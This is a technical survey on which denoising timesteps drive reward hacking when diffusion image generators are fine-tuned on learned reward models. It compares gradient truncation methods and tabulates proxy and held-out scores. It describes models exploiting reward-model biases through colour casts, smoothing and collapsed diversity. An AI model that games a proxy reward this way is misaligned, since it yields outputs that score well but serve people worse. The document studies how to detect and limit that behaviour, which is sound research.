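# Which denoising timesteps drive reward hacking in diffusion fine-tuning

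## What does each denoising step decide, and what counts as reward hacking?

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. The text-to-image generators Stable Diffusion and FLUX both work this way. Each pass through the network is one denoising timestep, and an image typically takes between 10 and 50 of them. After the original training, developers often train the model further so that its images score higher on some automatic measure of quality, which is called reward fine-tuning. The images usually improve at first, but past a certain point the score keeps rising while the images get worse, with lurid colours, smeared backgrounds or near-identical results for the same prompt. This is called reward hacking, or reward overoptimization in some papers.

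A diffusion model forms an image over a sequence of denoising steps, so some steps might contribute more to reward hacking than others. If so, a developer could fine-tune only the harmless steps.

### How noise becomes a picture

Training runs in the opposite direction from generation. It takes a clean picture, written x0, and a field of random numbers of the same size, and blends the two:

x_t = (1 − t)·x0 + t·noise

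t runs from 0 (the clean picture) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the blend, t and the text prompt, and learns to output the velocity, v = noise − x0, the direction in which the blend moves as t grows. The training loss is the squared difference between the network's output and the true velocity. This straight-line method is called flow matching, and recent generators increasingly use it. Older diffusion models blend with other weights and usually predict the noise itself. The difference matters little here because a prediction of the noise, the velocity or the clean picture can be converted into either of the others by algebra (Davidson, Issachar and Benaim, 2026, *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling*). In most current systems, x0 is a latent, a compressed version of the picture that a separate decoder turns into pixels at the end.

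To generate, a sampler draws pure noise at t = 1 and walks t down to 0. At each step it asks the network for a velocity and moves a small distance Δ against it:

x_(t−Δ) = x_t − Δ·v

Rearranging the blending formula gives the predicted clean image, x_t − t·v, which is the network's one-step guess at the finished image from any point in sampling. Each sampling step amounts to forming this guess and then mixing noise back in at the next, slightly lower level. Near t = 1 the guess is a blur, because many pictures could lie behind the same noise and predicting their average minimizes the squared-error loss. Near t = 0 the guess is almost identical to the final image.

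The sampler above is deterministic, so the same starting noise and prompt give the same picture. A stochastic sampler adds a little fresh noise at every step and removes more noise to compensate. Some fine-tuning methods need that randomness.

From here on, early steps are the first steps of sampling, when noise dominates, and late steps are the last ones before the finished image. Papers index time in different directions, so "early t" or "small t" in one paper can mean the opposite in another. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) puts noise at t = 0 and data at t = 1, and notes that diffusion papers do the reverse. Davidson and colleagues use the flow-matching blend but put noise at t = 1, as the formulas above do. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses both directions in a single definition, with one index counting noise levels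 down and another counting decisions up.

### Why layout comes before texture

In the blend, the picture has weight 1 − t and the noise has weight t, so the ratio of signal power to noise power is ((1 − t)/t)². This ratio is about 0.012 at t = 0.9, 1 at t = 0.5, and 81 at t = 0.1.

Those figures treat the image as a whole, but an image is made up of patterns at different spatial frequencies, from broad patches of light and dark at the low end to edges, hair and grain at the high end. Natural images carry most of their power at low frequencies. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (Xiao, Chao and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual rule that power is proportional to frequency raised to an exponent between −2 and −3, so a pattern ten times finer has 100 to 1,000 times less power. The noise is white, meaning equally strong at all frequencies, so it hides the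 finest patterns longest.

A band whose power is P times that of the full-strength noise matches the noise at t = √P/(1 + √P). That is t ≈ 0.91 for a strong coarse band with P = 100 and t ≈ 0.09 for a weak fine band with P = 0.01. With 50 evenly spaced steps, the coarse band emerges from the noise within the first five steps and the fine band only within the last five.

Davidson and colleagues measured the order directly. At each step they took the predicted clean image, split it by frequency, and computed how close each band already was to the same band in the finished image:

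progress = 1 − |final − predicted|² / |final|²

A value of 1 means that the band has reached its final form. Low frequencies did so early in sampling, while the values for high frequencies rose gradually and reached 1 only at the very end. The index uses the model's own final image as the reference, so it measures when each band reaches its final form, regardless of whether the image is good.

Xiao and colleagues ran the early steps at low resolution, which cannot hold fine detail, and enlarged the image partway through sampling. On FLUX this cut computation by about 40%, while the score from ImageReward, a learned measure of image quality, fell only from 1.095 to 1.049. The loss should have been larger if the early steps mattered much for texture. *Disentangling Dual Image References in Frequency Aware Diffusion Models for Personalized Generation* (2026) provides weaker evidence. Mean brightness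 barely changed during denoising (119.5 to 120.9), while the average gradient, a measure of sharpness, rose from 59 to 234. Mean brightness is a poor proxy for layout, though, because two very different compositions can share it.

The coarse-to-fine order is less pronounced in latents than in pixels. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) fitted an exponent of about 1.29 to a four-channel latent space. At that exponent, a pattern ten times finer is about twenty times weaker, compared with at least a hundred times weaker in pixels. *Toward Diffusible High-Dimensional Latent Spaces* (2025) found that latents do not concentrate information in a narrow low-frequency band as pixels do. The order also results from using white noise. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) points out that if the noise had the same spectrum as the images, every frequency would have the same signal-to-noise ratio at a given step,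 and fine detail could appear at any time.

Fine-tuning papers usually describe this in everyday terms. *Towards Better Alignment* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues) assigns layout to the early steps, style to the middle and object detail to the late ones. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) assigns structure to the early steps, and texture and colour to the late ones. Colour only partly fits that scheme. The colour of a petal's edge is fine detail, but a tint over the whole picture has close to the lowest possible frequency, so on the spectral argument it ought to settle early. Overall tints are among the most common signs of reward hacking.

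### Proxy scores and gold scores

Asking people to rate every image during training is impractical, as *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) notes, so developers use a reward model, a network trained on past human judgements to output a score. HPSv2 and PickScore start from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, and are further trained on human choices between images. The LAION aesthetic predictor is a small network that takes CLIP's features as input, and ImageReward starts from BLIP, another image-and-text model. Other rewards are rules, such as an OCR reward, which reads the lettering in the picture, and GenEval, which checks whether the right objects appear in the right number and place. The score that training maximises is the proxy reward.

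The reward models used as proxies have known biases. Shen and colleagues report that HPSv2 favors reddish images, PickScore purple ones and ImageReward overexposed ones. They also cite agreement rates among human annotators of only 65.7% for ImageReward's test set and 59.7% for HPSv2's dataset, so the human preferences these models are meant to predict are themselves inconsistent. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 202 pairs of images in which one image had a visible defect, such as a duplicated limb. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, which is close to chance. The aesthetic predictor did so in 42% and ImageReward in 68%.

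The proxy is checked against a gold score, the best available stand-in for true quality, which comes from human raters or from reward models not used in training. Reward hacking is a rise in the proxy while the gold score stalls or falls. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a proxy is hackable if a model that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the model that training started from. A stall alone does not meet it. The looser definition is more useful for asking about timesteps because it detects the problem before image quality falls below its starting level.

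Most studies get their gold scores by cross-reward evaluation, training on one reward model and testing on others. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) did a version of this in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, where they trained on PickScore and tested on HPSv2. Zhang and colleagues measured hacking by plotting the training score against the held-out score, where a curve that flattens or bends down indicates hacking. He and colleagues found a clear case when they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the OCR reward for 600 steps with no penalty for drifting from the original model. The OCR score rose from 0.58 to 0.93, while the score from HPSv3, a newer preference model, fell from 9.70 to 8.11, ImageReward fell from 0.83 to 0.61, and image diversity fell from 21.84 to 18.15.

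If scores fall on several held-out judges at once, that is fairly good evidence of reward hacking, but a rise is much weaker evidence that no hacking occurred. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 with several methods, including ReFL, DanceGRPO and their own SRPO, and had trained annotators grade the results on 500 prompts.

| Model | HPS (proxy) | PickScore | ImageReward | Rated excellent overall by people |
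|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, unchanged | 0.289 | 22.67 | 1.115 | 5.3% |
| After ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 1.195 | 3.1% |
| After DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 1.218 | 3.7% |
| After SRPO | 0.289 | 23.04 | 1.118 | 29.4% |

With ReFL and DanceGRPO, held-out scores rose along with the proxy score, but human raters liked the images less. With SRPO, the proxy score did not change and human approval rose more than fivefold. The team developed SRPO and reimplemented ReFL themselves, so the size of the gap deserves some caution. Still, all three models would have passed cross-reward evaluation on PickScore and ImageReward. One likely reason is that HPS and PickScore are both derived from CLIP.

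Held-out judges also miss faults that appear only across a set of images. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, followed a model during training on GenEval. In the first 30 training steps, its ImageReward score rose from 0.84 to 1.12, while a measure of diversity among images for the same prompt fell from 0.302 to 0.179. ImageReward scores each image separately, so it cannot detect that the images have become alike. For that reason, the team reports held-out rewards but does not use them to measure hacking. Clark and colleagues count this loss of diversity as reward hacking. When two studies disagree about which steps cause hacking, it is worth checking first whether they measured the same symptom.

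### Two ways to train on a reward

Backpropagation through sampling treats the whole route from noise to picture to score as one calculation, and uses the chain rule to work out how a small change in each network weight would change the score. It needs a differentiable reward model, which rules out most rule-based rewards, and a lot of memory, because the calculation passes through the network once per step. Clark and colleagues ran it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 sampling steps, and saved memory by storing only the input to each step and recomputing the rest. They reached high aesthetic scores more than 200 times faster than the reinforcement-learning method they compared against. Most users apply truncated backpropagation, which cuts off the gradient so that only the last few steps contribute. ReFL similarly stops at a random step towards the end of sampling and scores the predicted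 clean image there.

Policy-gradient fine-tuning needs only the value of the score, so it works with any reward. It relies on a stochastic sampler, in which the network sets the average of the next noisy image and random noise is added, so that each step has a definite probability. The method generates a group of pictures for one prompt (24 in the experiments of He and colleagues) and subtracts the group's average score from each picture's score. It then adjusts the weights to make the steps that produced above-average pictures more probable and the steps that produced below-average ones less probable. Every step of a picture receives the same credit. An importance ratio and clipping limit the size of each update. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO work this way. Passaro and colleagues describe a newer branch that treats the finished picture as a single action instead of using the individual steps.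 It adds noise to the picture again at random levels and retrains the network on it in proportion to its score. Users of this approach report training up to about 50 times faster.

Both families usually store what they learn in a LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The original weights W stay frozen and training adjusts only two thin matrices, B and A, so a layer that used to turn its input x into Wx now outputs Wx + BAx. Multiplying BA by a number between 0 and 1 gives a model between the original and the fine-tuned one, and multiplying it by 0 restores the original exactly. An experimenter can also change this multiplier while an image is being generated, using the fine-tuned model for some denoising steps and the original for the rest.

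A diffusion model, fine-tuned or not, uses the same weights at every denoising step and receives the timestep t as an input, so no weights are specific to one step. Clark and colleagues computed gradients through only the final sampling step, but the resulting LoRA changed the model's behavior along the whole chain, from the noisy steps on.

### Three questions in one

For this reason "which timesteps drive reward hacking" can mean three different things, and each calls for its own experiment.

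- **Which steps supply the training gradient?** An experimenter finds out by training on different steps and comparing how the proxy and gold scores move.
- **At which steps do the changed weights alter the picture?** Switching the LoRA on for only part of sampling tests this, with no new training.
- **At which steps does the visible fault become fixed?** The predicted clean images show it, since they record when a tint or an extra limb appears and stops being reversible.

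The answers can differ even for one model. Suppose a generator trained on HPSv2 through only its final step produces images with a red cast. The gradient came from a late step, but the changed weights act at every step, and the cast, being a property of the whole picture, may already be in place while the image is still mostly noise. The literature often conflates these questions. Shen and colleagues write that hacking "predominantly occurs at high-frequency timesteps", meaning late ones, which sounds like a claim about when the fault appears. Elsewhere in the same paper, they argue that methods that train only late steps overfit the reward, which is a claim about which steps supply the gradient. Both claims could be true, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other, so the following sections treat the three questions separately.

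## How far back should the reward gradient travel through sampling?

Backpropagation through sampling lets a developer choose which denoising steps supply the training gradient. The chain rule splits the gradient of the final reward into one term per step, and every method in this family keeps some of those terms and drops or simplifies the rest.

### One term for each step

Number the steps by how many remain, so that in a 50-step sampler step 50 comes first, when the picture is pure noise, and step 1 comes last. Write x_i for the noisy picture that enters step i, h for the distance the sampler moves in one step, and θ for the trainable weights. Each step computes

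x_(i−1) = x_i − h·v(x_i)

where v is the network's output. A small change in θ alters v at every step. At step i it shifts the outgoing picture by −h·∂v(x_i)/∂θ, and this shift then passes through all the later steps before it reaches the finished picture x_0. Each later step s multiplies the shift by a matrix, the Jacobian of that step:

J_s = I − h·∂v(x_s)/∂x_s

The identity matrix I carries the shift forward unchanged. The other part is the network's reaction to receiving a slightly different picture. Adding up the contributions of all the steps gives the gradient of the reward r:

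dr/dθ = Σ_i ∂r/∂x_0 · J_1 · J_2 ⋯ J_(i−1) · (−h·∂v(x_i)/∂θ)

The term for step 1 contains no Jacobians, and the term for step 50 contains 49 of them.

That product can grow or shrink very quickly. Suppose each Jacobian has a norm of 1.1 and stretches the gradient by 10%. The term for step 50 then grows by a factor of 1.1^49, or about 107, while the term for step 1 keeps its size. If all 50 steps start with equally large contributions that point the same way, the first ten steps of sampling supply 62% of the total and the last ten supply 1.4%. With a norm of 0.9, the factor for step 50 is about 0.006, so the early steps contribute almost nothing to the gradient even without truncation.

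Clark and colleagues found that the gradient grows as it passes back through more steps of Stable Diffusion, which is the usual finding for image generators. *EasyTune* (2026) reports that in diffusion models that generate motion, the gradient instead decays towards zero at high-noise steps, so those steps receive too little training. The formula allows both growth and decay, so the behaviour has to be measured for each model and sampler.

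Truncated backpropagation treats x_K, the image that enters step K, as a constant. This removes the terms for all earlier steps from the gradient sum and leaves the last K terms unchanged. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) proves that the last K terms are unchanged and notes that the earlier steps receive no reward signal. The truncated gradient is therefore biased, meaning that even averaged over many images it does not point in the direction of the full gradient. Its updates still affect the early steps because all steps share weights, but it contains no information about which changes there would raise the reward.

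Researchers originally truncated the gradient to save memory. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* that the full gradient through 50 steps of Stable Diffusion would need about 1 terabyte of GPU memory for a single image. Training only a LoRA halves that, and recomputing intermediate results reduces it to about 15 gigabytes. The full gradient is therefore feasible, though it takes more computing time, so the depth can now be chosen by its effect on results.

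### Six methods as settings of one algorithm

Clark and colleagues described ReFL and their own DRaFT methods as one training loop with different settings. *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2024) extended the loop to cover AlignProp, from Prabhudesai's team, and its own method, DRTune. Each method generates a picture, scores it, computes a gradient and updates the weights. The methods differ in which denoising steps contribute to the gradient, which picture the reward model scores, and whether the gradient may pass through the network's input, which introduces the Jacobians.

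| Method | Steps that contribute | Picture that the reward model scores | Gradient through the network's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | All 50 | Finished picture | Yes |
| DRaFT-K | The last K | Finished picture | Yes, within the last K |
| DRaFT-LV | The last one, repeated with fresh noise | Finished picture and its repeats | Does not arise |
| ReFL | One random late step | Predicted clean image at that step | Does not arise |
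| AlignProp | The last K, with K random each time | Finished picture | Yes, within the last K |
| DRTune | About 5, evenly spaced over all 50 | Predicted clean image at a random late step | No |

*ImageReward* (2023) introduced both ReFL and the ImageReward reward model. ReFL stops sampling at a random step, which was one of the last 20 in Clark's experiments. Its gradient has a single term and no Jacobians. Skipping the remaining steps saves time, but the reward model scores a blurrier picture. If ReFL always stops at the last step, it is the same method as DRaFT-1.

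DRaFT-LV (for "low variance") also trains only the last step. It adds a little noise back to the finished picture, removes it with one network call, scores the result, and adds the gradient of that score to the total. Clark's team found that repeating this twice made training about twice as efficient as DRaFT-1 for roughly 10% more computation.

AlignProp draws K at random between 0 and 50 for every update because a fixed K biases training towards short-range effects. Randomising K reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. A step contributes only when K is large enough to reach it, so the last step takes part in about 98% of updates and the first step of sampling in about 2%. Removing the bias would require dividing each term by its probability of inclusion, which the AlignProp formula doesn't do. In the toy case above, random truncation lowers the largest average multiplier from 107 to about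 9, which may be much of its practical benefit.

DRTune deals with the Jacobians directly. It blocks the gradient at the network's input, so that a shift made at an early step travels to the end only along the sampler's linear path. In the flow sampler above, this replaces every J_s with the identity:

dr/dθ ≈ Σ_(i in S) ∂r/∂x_0 · (−h·∂v(x_i)/∂θ)

Here S is a small set of evenly spaced steps with a random starting point. Each term is now independent of the others, so the program can train step 45 without computing gradients for steps 1 to 44. Other samplers rescale the picture at each step, which replaces the identity with a known number.

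*LeapAlign* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows what this shortcut leaves out, using an example with two steps. The full gradient has a term for each step plus a nested term, h²·∂v(x_1)/∂x_1·∂v(x_2)/∂θ. Suppose the weight change at step 2 moves a tree slightly to the left. The network then receives a different picture at step 1 and draws the leaves in a different place. The nested term accounts for this change in the network's output at step 1, and DRTune omits it. When Liang's team trained the earlier step through the nested term alone, keeping the term at full strength inflated the gradient and gave a lower HPSv2.1 score than removing it. Scaling it to 0.3 gave the best score, so the Jacobians carry some useful information.

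### Why shorter gradients scored higher

The best-known evidence for truncation is an ablation by Clark and colleagues. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 for 10,000 updates with different values of K and scored the results on the HPSv2 benchmark's test prompts.

| Setting | Steps in the gradient | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unchanged | – | 0.2695 |
| DRaFT (K = 50) | All | 0.3033 |
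| K = 30 | Last 30 | 0.3116 |
| K = 10 | Last 10 | 0.3431 |
| K = 5 | Last 5 | 0.3500 |
| K = 1 | Last 1 | 0.3467 |
| DRaFT-LV | Last 1, repeated | 0.3536 |

Every setting had the same number of updates, so the deep settings used far more computation, yet they scored lower. The full gradient achieved less than half the improvement of K = 1. With the aesthetic predictor as the reward, performance also fell once K went above 10.

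Exploding gradients explain part of this. Clark's team found that gradient norms rose with K. They also varied the clipping threshold, the limit above which a gradient is scaled down, from 0.001 to 1,000. DRaFT-1 trained almost identically at every threshold. DRaFT-50 improved substantially at the strictest threshold, but a gap remained.

Clipping changes a gradient's length but not its direction, which is also a problem. The angle between the K = 1 gradient and the deeper ones grew with K, and above K = 30 they were nearly orthogonal. This is expected from the toy case, where the early terms dominate the sum. Two unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of thousands of weights are almost always nearly orthogonal, so the measurement means that the last step's gradient has little in common with the whole chain's. It gives no reason to think that they conflict.

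These results don't show that early steps are inherently hard to train. Wu and colleagues saw the same explosion on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with gradient norms climbing rapidly once K passed about 15. When they blocked the gradient at the network's input, which removed the Jacobian product, the climb disappeared. DRaFT through all the steps, which had failed to optimise in their setup, then began to work, and AlignProp reached a similar reward in about half as many iterations, with early steps still contributing in both cases.

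Passing the gradient through a few sampling steps instead of one seems to help. K = 5 beat K = 1 in the table above. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), which fine-tunes video generators, reports overall scores of 53.16, 54.36, 55.05 and 55.38 for K = 1 to 4, while peak memory rose from 56 to 75 gigabytes. The gain from K = 3 to K = 4 is about the size of the variation between repeated runs.

### Symmetry, a reward that needs the early steps

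Wu's team compared the methods at equal compute, which is fairer than equal updates because the deeper methods are slower. Each method had two hours on four A100 GPUs to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a separate run for each of seven rewards. One reward was left–right symmetry, with the loss

‖I − flip(I)‖₁ / std(I)

where flip(I) is the mirror image of picture I, and the division by the spread of pixel values stops the model from succeeding with a blank picture. A loss of 0 means perfect symmetry. The team added CLIPScore, a measure of match to the prompt, to keep the pictures on topic.

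| Method | HPSv2.1 (higher is better) | Aesthetic score (higher is better) | Symmetry loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL, last 10 steps | 39.18 | 9.585 | 0.7512 |
| ReFL, last 20 steps | 39.43 | 9.911 | 0.7328 |
| DRaFT-LV | 39.02 | 9.615 | 0.7648 |
| DRaFT-10 | 37.62 | 8.317 | 0.7250 |
| AlignProp | 34.04 | 6.627 | 0.7840 |
| DRTune | 40.63 | 10.360 | 0.0551 |

DRTune has a small lead on HPSv2.1 and is the only method that worked on symmetry. The symmetry result fits the coarse-to-fine order of denoising. Whether a picture is symmetric depends mostly on where the large shapes sit, and those positions settle in the early steps. By the last step, a face on the left of the frame will stay there, so the gradient from that step can only adjust details. Moving the face to the centre requires a change at an earlier step, before its position settles.

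AlignProp also reaches the early steps, but it had the worst symmetry loss of all. It reaches them rarely and through long products of Jacobians, and its updates are slow, so it completed fewer updates in two hours. A method needs a usable gradient at the early steps, beyond just including them in the sum.

The late-step methods also fail less completely than the table suggests. *ShortFT* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2025) repeated the symmetry test with longer training, six hours on two A800 GPUs, and with HPSv2 and PickScore instead of CLIPScore as the companion reward. DRaFT-LV reduced the loss from 0.853 for the unchanged model to 0.418, about half. Training on the last step evidently changes the layout somewhat, although slowly.

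ShortFT instead reaches the early steps by shortening the chain. It uses a distilled model, which another team had trained to imitate Stable Diffusion 1.5 in only four steps, to jump across long stretches of sampling. The gradient then passes through only a handful of network calls, so the method can keep every Jacobian. Training runs in four stages, starting with the early part of sampling and gradually replacing the jumps with Stable Diffusion's real steps. Each part of the chain has its own LoRA. The distilled model is not used at generation time.

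Under the six-hour budget, ShortFT reached a symmetry loss of 0.138, against 0.207 for DRTune. It also scored 33.88 on HPSv2, against 33.13 for DRaFT-LV and 32.79 for DRTune. Its separate LoRAs give it more trainable weights than its rivals, but a version without them still had a symmetry loss of 0.187. A complete gradient works when it passes through only a few Jacobians, so chain length is the likeliest cause of full backpropagation's poor results in Clark's ablation.

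### These tables measure ease of optimisation

Wu's comparison and the DRaFT ablation both report the reward that the model trained on. A higher score means that the method raised this proxy faster or further. The score doesn't measure whether the images improved, and a method that hacks the reward efficiently would also rank first.

DRTune's average aesthetic score suggests that this happened. It was 10.360, although the predictor is meant to rate pictures from 1 to 10. No human rater could have given that score, so the model had moved into a region where the predictor was extrapolating. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that rewards computed by a neural network are very likely to suffer from hacking, and that an over-optimised picture can have a very high aesthetic score but look worse.

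Wu's team claims, based on example pictures, that supervising early steps gives better global layout and a more natural appearance. They also ran a human study on a version of the larger model SDXL tuned with DRTune. Raters preferred it to the original SDXL 69% of the time and to the commercial generator Midjourney 37% of the time. But the study did not include a model tuned only on late steps, so it can't separate the effect of supervising early steps from the effect of reward fine-tuning in general. The team also stopped training early to avoid hacking and ran the LoRA at 0.7 of its full strength. Photographic prompts had one of the lowest win rates over SDXL, which the team attributed to a possible bias in the reward model.

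### Does a longer gradient cause collapse?

The case against backpropagating through every sampling step comes from AlignProp. Prabhudesai and colleagues report that when they did this, the model collapsed within two training epochs and produced the same image for every prompt. They attribute the collapse to the full gradient being so effective that it over-optimises the reward. To prevent this, they backpropagate through a random number of steps, K, and chose the range 0 to 50 because it did best with human evaluators.

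This is hard to reconcile with Clark's ablation, where the full gradient produced the lowest trained reward of any setting. An over-optimised model should score well on the reward it was trained on. The two results may describe different events, since a model damaged by an exploding gradient can also output the same image for every prompt without any reward hacking. The proxy reward at the time of collapse would distinguish the two, because reward hacking requires a high one. Prabhudesai's team list rewards for K = 1, K = 10 and random K, but not for the full gradient. Their learning rate was 0.001, five times the one in Clark's HPSv2 runs, which would make instability more likely.

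Truncation doesn't prevent collapse either. Clark and colleagues used gradients from the last step to train on the aesthetic predictor, with 45 animal names as prompts. The pictures improved at first, then converged on very similar high-reward images. Randomly disabling parts of the reward model (dropout) did not help, even at a rate of 95%. Adding a bonus for differences between pictures restored some variety but lowered the aesthetic score and could make the images overly stylised. Their models trained with DRaFT-1 on HPSv2 or PickScore alone also lost diversity and photorealism.

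Random truncation has the same limits. The AlignProp team still stopped training at the seventh epoch for rewards that ignore the prompt, such as the aesthetic score, because images drifted away from their prompts beyond a certain score. They name over-optimisation as an open problem for their method, so random truncation at best postpones the collapse.

The two teams also rank the values of K in opposite orders. After 100 epochs on HPSv2, Prabhudesai's team measured average rewards of 2.91 for K = 1, 3.14 for K = 10 and 3.30 for random K, on a scale ten times that of the DRaFT table. Their best result equals 0.330 on the DRaFT scale, which is below what Clark's team reached with K = 1. The K = 1 run by Prabhudesai's team was probably far from finished, perhaps because they had tuned the settings for longer gradients. Wu's equal-compute comparison, where AlignProp came last on HPSv2.1, is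 consistent with this.

Unlike the DRaFT and DRTune comparisons, AlignProp's includes human judgements of a deep method against a shallow one. In paired comparisons on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 500 responses per question and HPSv2 as the training reward, people preferred AlignProp's image quality to ReFL's in 71.2% of cases and its match to the prompt in 65.0%. This is modest evidence that sending the reward gradient further back through sampling can produce pictures that people like better. However, the study compares one checkpoint of each model after an equal number of updates, when ReFL may have been over- or under-trained. The AlignProp paper's example pictures show ReFL already over-optimised at 14 updates.

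### What the held-out scores show

Cross-reward evaluation would be a better test, but the early papers contain little of it. When Clark and colleagues tested their PickScore-trained models on HPSv2, DRaFT-1 scored 0.2875 and DRaFT-LV 0.2870, against 0.2695 for the unchanged model. Both improved, but only by about a quarter as much as DRaFT-1 did when trained on HPSv2 directly. They ran the test only for gradients from the last step, so it doesn't show whether K = 10 or K = 50 would have transferred better. They also trained models on HPSv2 and tested them on PickScore to compare ways to limit overfitting. Reducing the LoRA's strength worked better than stopping early or penalising drift from the original model, but every run again used DRaFT-LV.

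Two papers from 2026 have filled part of the gap. Both propose methods that reach the early steps without long Jacobian products. LeapAlign replaces the chain with two long jumps between randomly chosen steps, so the gradient contains one nested term at most. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, replay the sampler's real steps but let only a few of them carry a gradient. Their variant FlowBP-Bridge adds a single scaled-down Jacobian. They trained all the methods on HPSv2.1 and tested them on rewards outside the training. Their results for FLUX.1-dev, including the GenEval checks, were:

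| Method | HPSv2.1 (trained) | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval overall | GenEval position task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.3016 | 22.59 | 1.009 | 63.25 | 17.75 |
| ReFL (late step) | 0.3930 | 23.69 | 1.392 | 65.94 | 22.25 |
| DRaFT-LV (last step) | 0.3900 | 23.63 | 1.391 | 68.31 | 23.25 |
| DRTune (all parts) | 0.3920 | 23.67 | 1.427 | 66.78 | 20.75 |
| LeapAlign (all parts) | 0.4063 | 23.62 | 1.437 | 67.44 | 22.25 |
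| FlowBP-Bridge (all parts) | 0.4119 | 23.80 | 1.516 | 68.75 | 27.25 |

Every method raised every held-out score, so by this test none of them hacked the reward. The methods' ranking does not follow how far back their gradients travel. DRTune and LeapAlign did not beat DRaFT-LV on the position task, as they should have if reaching the early steps were what improves layout. The position task has only 400 images, so the sampling error is about two points and most of these differences are too small to interpret. Only FlowBP-Bridge scores clearly higher than the rest, and it comes from the team that ran the comparison.

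Liang and colleagues got a more favourable result for backpropagating deep into sampling. They also trained on HPSv2.1, but with prompts in the style of GenEval. LeapAlign reached an overall GenEval score of 0.742, against 0.710 for DRTune, the best of the other backpropagation methods, and 0.654 for the unchanged model. Drawing the two jumps from all of sampling also gave a better GenEval score than drawing them from the late half. Prompts about counts and positions may bring out the benefit, because style alone easily raises a preference reward on general prompts.

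LeapAlign had a higher trained reward than ReFL on both FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium but a lower PickScore (23.62 against 23.69, and 23.31 against 23.40), which is a small sign of extra reward hacking. It scored higher than ReFL on ImageReward, however, so the evidence is weak. The more serious limitation is that PickScore and ImageReward can miss hacking altogether, as they did for ReFL on FLUX.1-dev in the study by Shen and colleagues.

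The methods differ most clearly in diversity. *Adjoint Matching* (2024) compares DRaFT-1 with a method that treats fine-tuning as a control problem over the whole sampling path and penalizes departures from the original model. Both methods were trained on ImageReward with 40 sampling steps.

| Method | ImageReward (trained) | CLIPScore | PickScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-1 | 1.357 | 30.18 | 19.38 | 24.61 | 25.54 |
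| Adjoint matching | 0.892 | 31.23 | 19.65 | 24.92 | 35.13 |

DRaFT-1 did much better than adjoint matching on the proxy but worse on all three held-out scores and on diversity. The HPSv2 gap is within the reported error, but the diversity gap is far outside it. This looks like reward hacking from a gradient that reaches back only one step. However, adjoint matching both uses the whole path and has the penalty, so the penalty could also explain the difference.

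*Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) helps separate the two because it keeps a penalty and truncates the gradient to the last few steps, or only the last step in some versions. On the 4-billion-parameter FLUX.2-Klein model, trained on HPSv2 for 500 iterations, DRaFT and ReFL scored slightly higher on some quality measures, while the truncated adjoint methods kept much more variety among images for the same prompt. All of these methods used gradients from late steps, so the penalty is the more likely source of the difference.

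## Does training only the late steps cause more hacking?

Comparing fine-tuning methods can't show which steps cause hacking, because the methods also differ in which image the reward model scores and in how they weight and link the steps, as Wang and colleagues explain. Shen and colleagues varied only which steps carry the gradient. They trained one method on early steps, late steps or all steps, then asked people which model's images looked worst. People chose the model trained on late steps by a wide margin.

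### The case against the late steps

Training only the late steps can raise the score only through surface properties such as texture, sharpness, gloss and local contrast, and reward models are sensitive to these. HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward favour red, purple and overexposed images. Shen and colleagues also cite two other teams, including the developers of the FLUX.1 Krea generator, who found that reward models prefer smooth images with little detail. A fine-tuned model can exploit that preference at the last step by smoothing textures such as skin and foliage, whatever the picture contains.

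The information in the network's input may also limit which exploits it can learn at each step. At a late step, the input is an almost finished picture, so the network can learn a correction for a particular patch of skin or bark. At an early step, the input is mostly noise and is compatible with many finished pictures. The network can then only learn changes that raise the average score across all of them, so exploits that depend on fine detail should mostly cancel out. It can still learn a uniform tint, because making everything slightly purple requires no knowledge of the picture. On this reasoning, late training should cause over-smoothing and lost detail, while a colour cast could come from any step.

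Several other teams also suspect the late steps. *Flash-DMD* (2025) attributes reward hacking to the common practice of applying reward models at the final denoising stage. It says the practice persists because scoring at more steps would require decoding the latent each time, and because most reward models were trained on finished images and do not account for noise level. *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* (2025) reports that ReFL and DRaFT, which truncate the gradient, were more prone to overfitting on Stable Diffusion 3. Both papers' remarks concern whole methods, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that varies only the steps. In reinforcement learning, *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) proposes skipping updates in a "late-saturation" stage, though it also skips the noisiest early steps.

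### Training any step with Direct-Align

Early steps are hard to train on a reward because the reward model needs a clear picture, and the predicted clean image at high noise is a blur. Shen and colleagues designed a method called Direct-Align to get around this. The training program adds the noise itself, so it can also subtract most of it exactly:

1. Generate a finished picture x0 with the current model, without tracking gradients.
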